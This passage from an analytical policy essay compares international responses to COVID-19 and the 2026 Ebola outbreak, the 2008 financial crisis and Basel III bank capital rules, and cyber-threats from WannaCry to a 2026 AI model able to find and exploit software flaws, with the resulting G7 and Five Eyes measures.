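The reviews differed over how much the rules themselves were to blame. A committee that examined the regulations for WHO in 2021 found them largely sound but badly implemented. The Independent Panel wanted new powers for WHO, including the right to investigate outbreaks on site at short notice and to publish information without a government's approval. In 2022 the Lancet Commission, convened by a medical journal, blamed inadequate prevention, a lack of transparency, weak operational cooperation and an absence of international solidarity, according to a summary by Wilkinson and colleagues.

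These diagnoses fit together fairly well. The rules on reporting were usable, but governments sometimes ignored them, and there were hardly any rules on sharing masks or vaccines.

### Preparedness scores and what they predicted

Before 2020, experts had tried to measure how well countries would cope with a health emergency. In a joint external evaluation, which WHO introduced in 2016, a country invites foreign specialists to join its own officials in scoring abilities such as laboratory testing and disease surveillance from 1 to 5. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2019, used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100. The average was about 40, and the United States (83.5) and the United Kingdom (77.9) ranked highest.

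Both countries then had very high death tolls. In a 2020 paper in *Epidemiology and Infection*, Haider and colleagues found that neither the index nor the joint external evaluations correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. In a larger analysis of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators also found no meaningful link between the scores and infection or fatality rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. The researchers estimated that, if the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have cut infections by about 40%.

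Using raw death rates, however, biases the comparison against the index. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations, which COVID-19 hit hardest, and better records of causes of death. A poor country with a young population could look successful partly because it failed to record many of its deaths. Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* by using age-adjusted excess deaths, and found that higher index scores were associated with lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, so the result calls for some caution, but the adjustments are sensible.

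Most likely, the scores measured real capacities but not whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. A country with excellent laboratories could still fail to act in February 2020. Preparedness is worth having, but preparedness rankings do little to predict how a particular government will behave.

### The 2024 amendments and their first test

After COVID-19, WHO's members began two negotiations, one to amend the regulations and one for a new treaty. The first nearly collapsed over money, fairness and compliance. Members adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's Assembly, in the resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). WHO notified governments on 19 September (WHO, 2024). Most had ten months to reject the amendments, which took effect a year after the notice for governments that did not reject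 them.

The best-known amendment adds a level of alarm above the ordinary emergency. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- it has spread widely within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
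- it requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up, because a high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria. The new level gives legal meaning to "pandemic", the word many governments had waited for in March 2020. But the recommendations that follow a declaration are still not binding, so the new level's main effect will probably be to draw attention to the emergency.

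Other amendments deal with complaints from poorer countries. WHO must now work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and equipment during an emergency. A new financial mechanism is meant to help countries pay for surveillance and laboratories, though the amendments set no fixed contributions. A new committee of all the parties will oversee implementation, but in a "non-punitive" way.

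An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has tested the amended rules. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency, and WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out the reasons. The DRC had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had confirmed two cases in travellers from the DRC. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than detected. This species of the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

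The WHO director-general declared the emergency before the Emergency Committee met, and the committee later agreed with him. Three days after the declaration, he told reporters that no director-general had acted before the committee met until then (WHO, 2026). This was a change in practice, since in January 2020 the committee was divided and he waited a week before declaring an emergency. The change owed at least as much to his judgement as to the amendments, because the director-general already had the final say.

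The quick declaration did not stop the outbreak. By 24 November the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), and the emergency was still in force. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) noted in late August that Uganda, which received the same warning, had detected no new cases since 16 July. Uganda started with a couple of imported infections, while the DRC's outbreak was in a conflict zone where fighting had newly displaced more than 100,000 people and the virus had circulated for some time before anyone identified it.

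A declaration can't make up for late detection, insecurity or the lack of a vaccine. This one also came with little money of its own, as WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund by 20 May.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The second negotiation produced the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It deals with who gets vaccines and treatments, an issue during COVID-19 that the regulations had barely addressed. The treaty was still not in force in late 2026.

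The obstacle is an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". A country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, which manufacturers need to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. In return, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of the resulting products to WHO during an emergency and reserve a further 10% for WHO to buy at cost (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

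Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

The negotiators disagree mainly about when a company must commit itself. The African countries want a "federated" system in which countries or regional bodies keep control of pathogen data. A manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with whichever of them controls the data, and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, before using the material. More than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and many also want companies to pay subscriptions, license their products to other manufacturers and transfer technology. The European Union prefers a "hybrid" system with open databases and several routes to access.

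The argument for signing first comes from COVID-19. Scientists shared the virus's sequence freely within two weeks of the first notice, and the countries that most needed vaccines then had nothing left to bargain with. The argument for open databases is speed, since contract checks could delay research. Some also point out that companies may get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate argued in response in November that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

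In principle, a standard contract that companies sign before any outbreak would meet most of both sides' reasonable concerns. Access could then be immediate, because the obligations would already exist. The two sides would still have to agree on how much companies must give up and whether those that refuse to sign can still use the data. Americo Zampetti, the EU's negotiator, called the demand for contracts a "transactional approach" and complained that the whole agreement was being held hostage to the annex. His critics could fairly reply that last time they were promised vaccines without a contract.

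Negotiators disagree even about definitions. At the September 2026 session, they discussed what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to draw up a list and whether to leave out influenza, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries. Ramakrishnan describes a calm atmosphere and some convergence, but no consensus.

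In June, WHO appealed to outside forums for help in an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). The UN General Assembly later also called for the annex to be concluded. After another session in November, governments repeated their commitment to finish it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

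The United States will probably not be part of the result. It had been WHO's largest funder, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. It also rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, just before the deadline, so the new "pandemic emergency" rules do not bind it. Its absence matters even more for the annex, because several of the biggest vaccine makers are American. WHO could still sign contracts with them, but it could not count on the US government to make them take part.

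### Failure or slow success

Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a failure because it had the scale and urgency to force cooperation but produced little or no lasting international architecture. They attribute this to the dispute over the virus's origin, the politicisation of scientific expertise, and an information environment in which governments could blame one another instead of recognising a shared weakness. WHO was already too weak to take charge. They add that the Pandemic Agreement's provisions on fair access and steady funding are missing or non-binding in crucial places.

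The more hopeful reading is that the reforms after COVID-19 were not slow for rules of this kind. The revision that SARS unblocked took ten years from the first call to adoption and two more to enter into force. After COVID-19, amended regulations came within about four and a half years of the first cases and a treaty text within five and a half. Tedros told the negotiators in November 2026 that they did not need a perfect system, only one that works and can improve with experience. Some delegations told the Third World Network that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

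The evidence is encouraging on sharing warnings but discouraging on sharing supplies. States have steadily widened the duty to report, and WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency before its committee had met. Sharing vaccines costs governments and companies far more than sharing information, and states have agreed only on the outline of a deal to do it. The comparison with SARS also leaves out the risks of waiting. The DRC's Ebola outbreak grew past 12,000 cases while the annex was still under negotiation, and the memory of 2020, which led governments to negotiate, gets weaker every year.

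## The 2008 financial crisis and the Financial Stability Board

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on costly new rules for the world's banks in just over two years, without a treaty. The crisis began in the American housing market. Banks had lent to people with poor credit, packaged the loans into bonds and sold them around the world, so when borrowers stopped paying, the losses spread to many countries.

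### From Lehman Brothers to Basel III

The worst phase of the crisis began on 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Banks became afraid to lend to one another, and within weeks governments in the United States and Europe were rescuing some of their largest banks.

From 1999 until 2008, the G20 was only a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its national leaders met for the first time in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008. They agreed to bring emerging economies such as China into the Financial Stability Forum, according to doc.surf's online reference article *Financial Stability Board*. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors had set up this forum in 1999 to look for weak points in the financial system and exchange information, according to a speech published by the G7 and G20 Research Groups.

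At their second summit, in London on 2 April 2009, the G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a wider mandate. In Pittsburgh that September, they endorsed its charter and made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors and central banks that meets in Switzerland, wrote the new rules on bank capital. Its members founded it in 1974 in response to the failure of a German bank. The committee published the new rules in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman's bankruptcy, in *Basel III: A global regulatory framework for more resilient banks and banking systems*.

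### Why agreement came quickly

Wilkinson and colleagues point first to symmetric harm. All the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, so all of them wanted a remedy. They also all faced COVID-19 infections in 2020, but the remedies differed. A country that gave away vaccine doses in early 2021 had fewer for its own people, whereas the US Federal Reserve could lend dollars to foreign central banks in 2008 and get them back. Rescuing a bank also protected the foreign banks that had lent to it.

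Officials also understood how the crisis spread. Banks borrow from one another for short periods, often overnight. When one fails, lenders don't know which other banks are exposed to it, so they stop renewing their loans. Banks short of cash then sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and causes losses at other banks that hold the same assets. Because governments agreed on this explanation, they avoided the kind of dispute over causes that they had about COVID-19.

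The institutions were ready too. Central banks could act within hours under their existing powers. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, the Financial Stability Forum prepared a report for the G7 with proposals for making markets and institutions more resilient. These proposals were available when the crisis opened what Kingdon calls a policy window.

Another reason governments could agree in 2010 was that the Basel Committee gave banks until 2019 to meet the new requirements in full, which left much of the cost for later.

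### How resilience became a number

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before depositors are at risk. The strongest kind, common equity, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits.

The rules express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe government bond may count for nothing and an ordinary business loan may count in full. Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, common equity must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, up from as little as 2% before the crisis. Total capital, which includes some kinds of long-term debt, must be at least 8%.

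Every bank should hold a buffer of 2.5% in common equity above the minimum. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* describes this buffer as capital that banks build up in normal times and draw down when they incur losses. National authorities can add up to 2.5% more, usually when lending is growing dangerously fast. The largest banks also face a capital surcharge because their failure would do the most damage.

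Take an invented bank with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets and a surcharge of 1.5%, in a country that has not switched on the extra buffer for lending booms:

| Layer of common equity | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | €36 billion |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | €20 billion |
| Surcharge for a systemically important bank | 1.5% | €12 billion |
| Total | 8.5% | €68 billion |

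The bank also needs €28 billion of other capital to reach the 8% minimum for total capital.

If the bank holds exactly the required amount and then loses €12 billion, its common equity falls to €56 billion, or 7%. It can keep operating, because it is still well above the 4.5% minimum, but it must retain at least 60% of its earnings instead of paying them out to shareholders and staff. This share rises to 100% as the bank nears the minimum. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* also requires the bank to agree a plan with its supervisor for rebuilding its capital.

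The ratio is a numerical trigger, unlike the one in the nuclear convention, so a bank at 7% has little room to dispute whether the trigger applies.

Large banks may use their own models to estimate risk, so a bank can lower its capital requirement without changing its loans. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a new model that cut those assets from €800 billion to €700 billion would lower the requirement by €8.5 billion. Basel III limits this in two ways. Risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, and a separate leverage ratio compares capital with all of the bank's assets and commitments, without weighting them for risk.

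### How a bank's score sets its surcharge

The surcharge depends on how much harm a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely the failure is. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method, which gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border business, links with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services.

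For each indicator in a category, officials divide a bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply the result by 10,000. A bank with €2,000 billion of the sample's €80,000 billion in total exposures scores 250 for size. In the committee's hypothetical example, the same bank scores 208.3 for links with other firms, 391.7 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border business. It would score 836.7 for services that are hard to replace, but the rules cap that category at 500. The five scores average 282.5, which rounds up to 283 and puts the bank in the band for a 1.5% surcharge.

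Without the cap, the bank would score 350 and have to hold 2%, which is another €4 billion if it has the balance sheet in the table above. The committee introduced the cap because this category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments and the safekeeping of securities more than intended. These banks are also the ones customers would find hardest to replace in a crisis.

The FSB publishes the resulting list every November. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the latest one, from 25 November 2026, has 29 banks:

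| Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JP Morgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The authorities keep the top band empty as a deterrent. If a bank entered it, they would add another band above it with a surcharge of 4.5%. Supervisors can overrule the score only in exceptional cases.

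A weakness of the method is that it scores banks relative to the whole sample. The sample's total exposures grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank that also grew by 69% kept the same size score, although its failure would probably do more damage.

### Stress tests and resolution plans

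A capital ratio measures a bank's current capital, and a stress test estimates how far that ratio would fall in a severe recession. Supervisors design a hypothetical recession, with high unemployment and falling property prices, for example, and estimate each bank's losses over the next two or three years. If a bank's ratio fell by three percentage points, from 8.5% to 5.5%, it would still be above the minimum.

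The first big American stress test, in spring 2009, covered 19 banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Publishing the results helped calm investors, who had suspected every bank. In the United States, the results now help set each bank's binding capital buffer, while the European Central Bank uses its tests to set non-binding guidance. FXStreet's *US vs Eurozone bank capital requirements are hardly comparable* (2025) puts the average requirement for the largest banks, including that guidance, at about 11.5% in both the United States and the eurozone.

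Resolution plans set out how the authorities would close or restructure a bank over a weekend if its capital ran out, while keeping its payments and deposits working. Banks on the FSB's list must also hold enough long-term debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares, so that investors pay for the rescue instead of taxpayers. Since 2022, this debt and the bank's minimum capital have had to total at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, or €144 billion for the invented bank. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), senior regulators review whether each bank's plan would work.

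The surcharge is therefore mostly prevention, and the resolution plan is preparedness.

### Whether the reforms held

*On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) found that both the requirements and the capital that banks actually held rose between 2014 and 2025. By 2025 the average common equity requirement ranged from about 8% to 11% across seven jurisdictions. The figures, collected by hand, cover the 29 banks still listed as systemically important at the end of 2025. They therefore leave out Credit Suisse, the one listed bank that had to be rescued in 2023.

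Banks with more capital are not necessarily safer. Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, found little sign in share and option prices that investors thought large banks were less risky than before the crisis. The FSB was more favourable in its own 2021 evaluation, concluding that the reforms had made large banks more resilient and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs, although gaps remained. The FSB had promoted these reforms, so it had an interest in finding that they worked.

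Two shocks provide a more direct test. The first came in March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading and investors rushed to turn assets into cash. For a few days, even US government bonds were hard to sell. The large banks withstood this and kept lending. The worst strains were in investment funds and bond markets, and the FSB's review that November found that these strains would very likely have become much worse without central bank support. Governments also paid wages and guaranteed loans, which spared banks many of the losses that a recession of that size would normally have caused, so the episode was a fairly gentle test of bank capital.

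The shock of March 2023 hit banks themselves. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed on 10 March after it lost money on bonds as interest rates rose and depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. It was too small for the FSB's list of global systemically important banks, and the United States had exempted it from Basel III's main rule on holding cash and easily sold assets. Stress tests would not have helped much, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay near zero.

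Credit Suisse's failure is harder to explain away because the bank was on the FSB's list and its common equity stood at 14.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, far above the international minimum. Customers left anyway after years of scandals and losses. Switzerland had a resolution plan for the bank, which an FSB review later judged a workable alternative, but on 19 March 2023 the authorities chose a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS, creating an even larger bank that was too big to fail. The FSB then dropped Credit Suisse from its list and moved UBS up a band, as Inquirer reported.

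So the reforms probably helped stop both shocks from becoming another 2008, but both still required public money. Like the health preparedness scores, capital ratios don't measure how people will behave, in this case whether customers will trust the bank and whether officials will dare to use their plan.

### Who wrote the rules, and what they leave out

Poorer countries suffered from the crisis too, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that these countries had little say in the response because rich economies dominated the bodies that wrote the rules. Membership then widened, which answers the complaint for large emerging economies. The Korea Times' *What is FSB?* (2010) counted 12 new member countries, including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Korea. Most countries still have no seat and can only give their views through the FSB's regional consultative groups.

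A second criticism is that strict rules for banks push risky business elsewhere. The FSB reports that non-bank finance, which includes investment funds, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, reached $256.8 trillion in 2024 and grew twice as fast as banking that year. This total overstates the danger, since pension funds can't suffer runs the way banks can. But some funds can, as the events of March 2020 showed, and the FSB has so far produced mainly recommendations on these funds.

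### The FSB's limits and the pressure to loosen

The FSB cannot make law, inspect banks, impose fines or lend money. Its charter creates no legal obligations, so it relies on peer reviews among its members, publicity and pressure from the G20. In November 2026 it had to remind governments that faster and cheaper international payments, a G20 goal, depended on "effective jurisdictional implementation" (FSB, *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary*, 2026). Finance ministries still use forums of this kind to deal with new risks, and G7 finance ministries took up AI in 2026.

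Bank rules became binding because governments wrote them into national law. The American regulation, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, contains the Basel surcharge table almost unchanged, but it adds a second formula and requires banks to meet whichever surcharge is higher. Baudino and colleagues report that the second formula can raise the surcharge to 4.5%, although no bank currently has a surcharge above 2.5% under the Basel method.

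Governments can also remove rules they have put into national law. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *Bank Deregulation Primer* (May 2026) estimated that American regulators had given their largest banks relief worth about one percentage point of capital, and that British banks would get about three-quarters of a point. One point would be €8 billion for the invented bank. The American banks had already used about two-thirds of their relief and added $1.1 trillion in assets in two quarters.

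Supporters of these changes say that the rules have become too complicated and that countries with stricter versions put their own banks at a disadvantage. They can also point out that the United States started well above the international minimum, so it can loosen its rules considerably and still comply. But loosening could encourage free-riding, because a country that loosens first wins business for its banks, while other countries would share the cost if one of those banks failed. Basel III's minimum is supposed to stop countries from competing in this way. If a major economy went below it, the FSB could do little more than publish the fact.

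## Cyber-attacks, from WannaCry to AI models that can hack

States have no common minimum standard for the security of computer networks comparable to Basel III's minimum for bank capital. They had an obvious occasion to start on one in May 2017, when the malicious program WannaCry disrupted hospitals, factories and ministries around the world within a day. Several countries tightened their own defences afterwards, but little changed internationally. In 2026 governments reacted to a different kind of shock. An AI model had proved able to find and exploit software flaws, although nobody had yet used one to cause a disaster on WannaCry's scale.

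### How WannaCry spread

WannaCry was ransomware. It encrypted victims' files and demanded money to unlock them, at first $300 in bitcoin. It was also a worm, meaning it copied itself between computers without anyone opening an email or clicking a link. It got in through a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files and printers. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about this flaw for years and kept it secret to use it for spying.

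1. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch, an update that repairs the flaw.
2. On 14 April an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it.
3. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, which used that tool.
4. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact a meaningless web address before doing anything else, and he registered the address. WannaCry's makers had built it to stop when the address answered, so most new infections ended.

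Anyone who had installed the patch in those 59 days was safe. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, among them the carmaker Renault and Russia's interior ministry. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the losses at up to $4 billion, but such figures are rough because few victims publish their costs. The damage could easily have been worse, since Hutchins registered the address only to track the infections and did not know that doing so would stop them.

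### The harm to Britain's health service

The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. It also disrupted nearly 600 family doctors' practices. More than half of the affected trusts were not infected but lost access to shared systems or shut down their own as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and emergency patients in five areas had to travel further for treatment.

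*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no measurable rise in deaths. The health department estimated the cost of the attack at £92 million. Only about £20 million of that came from the week of the attack, and most of the rest went on restoring computers and data.

The auditors concluded that fairly simple steps would have protected every infected organisation. Inspectors had checked 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The health department had a plan for a cyber-attack but had never rehearsed it with local hospitals, so when email went down, staff used telephones and WhatsApp instead.

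Governments made domestic reforms fairly quickly after WannaCry. In 2018 the British government promised £150 million over three years for the health service's cybersecurity and made a deal with Microsoft to move the service's computers to a newer version of Windows. New regulations that May let British authorities fine operators of essential services up to £17 million for poor security, but these implemented an EU directive from 2016 and were not a response to WannaCry. In November 2017 the White House published the rules American agencies follow when deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, which still let them keep a flaw secret for their own use.

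### Norms for states at the United Nations

Twenty-five government experts on cybersecurity had been negotiating at the United Nations since August 2016. They met in New York for their last session on 19 June 2017, five weeks after the WannaCry attack, which gave them a timely chance to respond. They could build on eleven norms for how states should behave online, which an earlier group had agreed on in 2015. The General Assembly had called on all states to follow these norms, without making them binding. Under the norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, should help a country whose infrastructure comes under attack, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

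Several of these norms were relevant to WannaCry. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and other governments blamed North Korea for the attack, which had disrupted hospitals. North Korea denied responsibility. The NSA's long silence about the flaw was also hard to reconcile with the norm on reporting.

The experts nevertheless failed to agree, mainly because of a legal dispute. The United States and its allies wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would legitimise military retaliation and turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China reportedly resisted too. The American expert, Michele Markoff, answered that governments that would not affirm these rules seemed to want no limits on their actions in cyberspace. Four days after the session ended, a second worm, NotPetya, spread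 from Ukraine, partly through the same Windows flaw, but it did not lead to an agreement either. The White House later blamed Russia's military for the attack and put the damage at more than $10 billion.

In 2017, as after Chernobyl, negotiators had a shock, a forum and an existing text. The most likely explanation for the different outcome is that governments had less of a shared interest. After Chernobyl, none of them wanted another reactor fire, but in 2017 several were carrying out cyber-attacks and others were keeping software flaws secret for their spies. A rule strong enough to have prevented WannaCry would have restricted their own agencies.

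In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups. Russia proposed one open to every member, and the United States wanted another small group of experts. Both reached consensus in 2021, mostly by restating the norms of 2015. A second open group worked from 2021 to 2025. Its most practical product is a directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024.

Each state may name a diplomat and a technical specialist for the directory, and more than 100 states have done so. If an attack on one country's power grid seems to come from computers in another, officials can look up whom to call. The UN's disarmament office sends the contacts regular test messages, a check that the 1986 nuclear convention did not require. But states don't have to report attacks through the directory or answer within a set time.

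In July 2025 the group agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, where all members can continue to discuss threats, norms and help for poorer countries. It works by consensus, and the norms remain voluntary. The General Assembly adopted a binding treaty on cybercrime in December 2024, but it covers criminal investigations and evidence sharing and does little to restrain states. These results came seven or eight years after WannaCry, so little of the credit for them can go to the attack.

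### Claude Mythos Preview and the time left to patch

The next shock came from a test in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to beat a small, weakly defended practice network at Britain's AI Security Institute, the successor to the AI Safety Institute of 2023. Researchers use such networks to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack, from finding a way in to taking over the system, which is much harder than solving separate puzzles.

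Defenders can also use a model that finds security flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so that they could scan their own systems, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on who gets such a model first and how fast defenders can fix the flaws.

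Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install each patch. WannaCry came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, so the bank would have been protected 29 days before the attack. If an AI model can study a new patch and build an attack in two days, the same bank is exposed for 28 days. The number of flaws also matters. If a model finds 600 flaws in the bank's systems and the staff can repair 20 a day, repairing them all takes 30 days. If 40 of those flaws would let an intruder reach the payment system, repairing those first takes two days.

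In July, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that banks needed to decide which systems to fix first and that the G7 would discuss criteria for this, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026).

She had been warning of the danger since April. On 24 April she met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the country's three largest banks and its stock exchange operator. She told them that the crisis was already at hand, according to *アクセスFSA* (2026), a newsletter from Japan's Financial Services Agency. She argued that financial firms are closely connected and process transactions in real time, so an attack on one of them can quickly unsettle markets and customers.

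In May Katayama got Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, to agree that allies should respond together, according to her remarks in Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). A week later the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris and agreed that their experts would exchange more information. Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) attributes this decision to "recent developments in frontier AI models such as Mythos". Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

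### Washington's order and the Evian summit

On Friday 12 June, three days before the G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user. Reuters reported that President Trump had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them, citing national security. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes the order as one to suspend the models altogether. Either way, America's allies learned that Washington could cut off their access to the best American models overnight.

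This put access on the summit's agenda alongside safety. Three diplomats told Reuters about a plan to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restrictions. The partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Delegates discussed the plan mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European access was in America's interest too, because "our financial systems are interconnected" (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

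The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a session on the last day, along with the heads of leading AI companies from the other G7 members and one from India. Bitter takes the presence of these other companies as a sign that the allies also wanted to depend less on the United States. Emmanuel Macron, the host, said he expected progress on access within weeks. Bitter also mentions reports of an American-led coalition built on the "trusted partner" idea, but the leaders published no terms for it at Evian. Anthropic introduced successors to both models in November.

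The access plan is awkward for global cooperation because it would protect trusted partners first. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Indonesia runs much the same software as one in France, and an attacker can exploit the same flaw in any of them. Bitter also points out that the G7's framework excludes China.

### What the leaders asked for

The G7 leaders made their formal request in one paragraph of an economic statement, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They wanted the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practices, "as appropriate". They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies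 and existing G7 groups.

Much of this was already under way. In their communiqué of 19 May, the G7 (2026) finance ministers had said in nearly the same words that the Cyber Expert Group was mapping AI's cyber risks and would share information and identify best practices "where appropriate". They had also welcomed discussions on AI among officials and financial institutions. The leaders brought in technology companies and gave the work their political backing, but they set no deadline and did not say what information anyone should share.

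The G7 founded the Cyber Expert Group in 2015 to coordinate cybersecurity policy among its financial authorities, according to Compliance Alliance, an American compliance firm. In an October 2025 statement, before the alarm about Mythos, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to monitor AI and address the cyber risks it may create. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025) noted that the statement was meant to raise awareness and did not set guidance or regulatory expectations.

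Five days after the summit, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, addressed companies directly. They warned that frontier AI would fundamentally change attack and defence within months, as Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reported. They also told organisations to assume that some attacks would succeed and to prepare to contain them. Most of their five recommendations would have helped against WannaCry:

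| Five Eyes advice, June 2026 | The situation in May 2017 |
|---|---|
| Cut unnecessary access and connections | The worm travelled over file-sharing connections |
| Patch faster | The patch had been available for 59 days |
| Deal with old, unsupported systems | Some hospital equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014 |
| Strengthen controls on who can log in | Little help, as the worm needed no password |
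| Test response plans and train staff | Hospitals had never rehearsed the national plan |

The overlap with earlier advice is slightly discouraging. Organisations have known for years what to do, and many still don't do it because it costs money and interrupts their work. The new advice is to use AI to look for flaws and unusual activity, which again requires access to good models.

### Rehearsing an attack on the financial system

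A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis. The crisis might be a hack of a company that processes payments for banks in four countries. On a Friday evening, the players learn only that transfers in one country are failing. They have to decide whom to call, whether to tell banks to disconnect from the company, and what to say in public. The organisers then report the same failure in a second country. Later, the company says its systems are clean, and the players must decide what proof they need before the banks reconnect.

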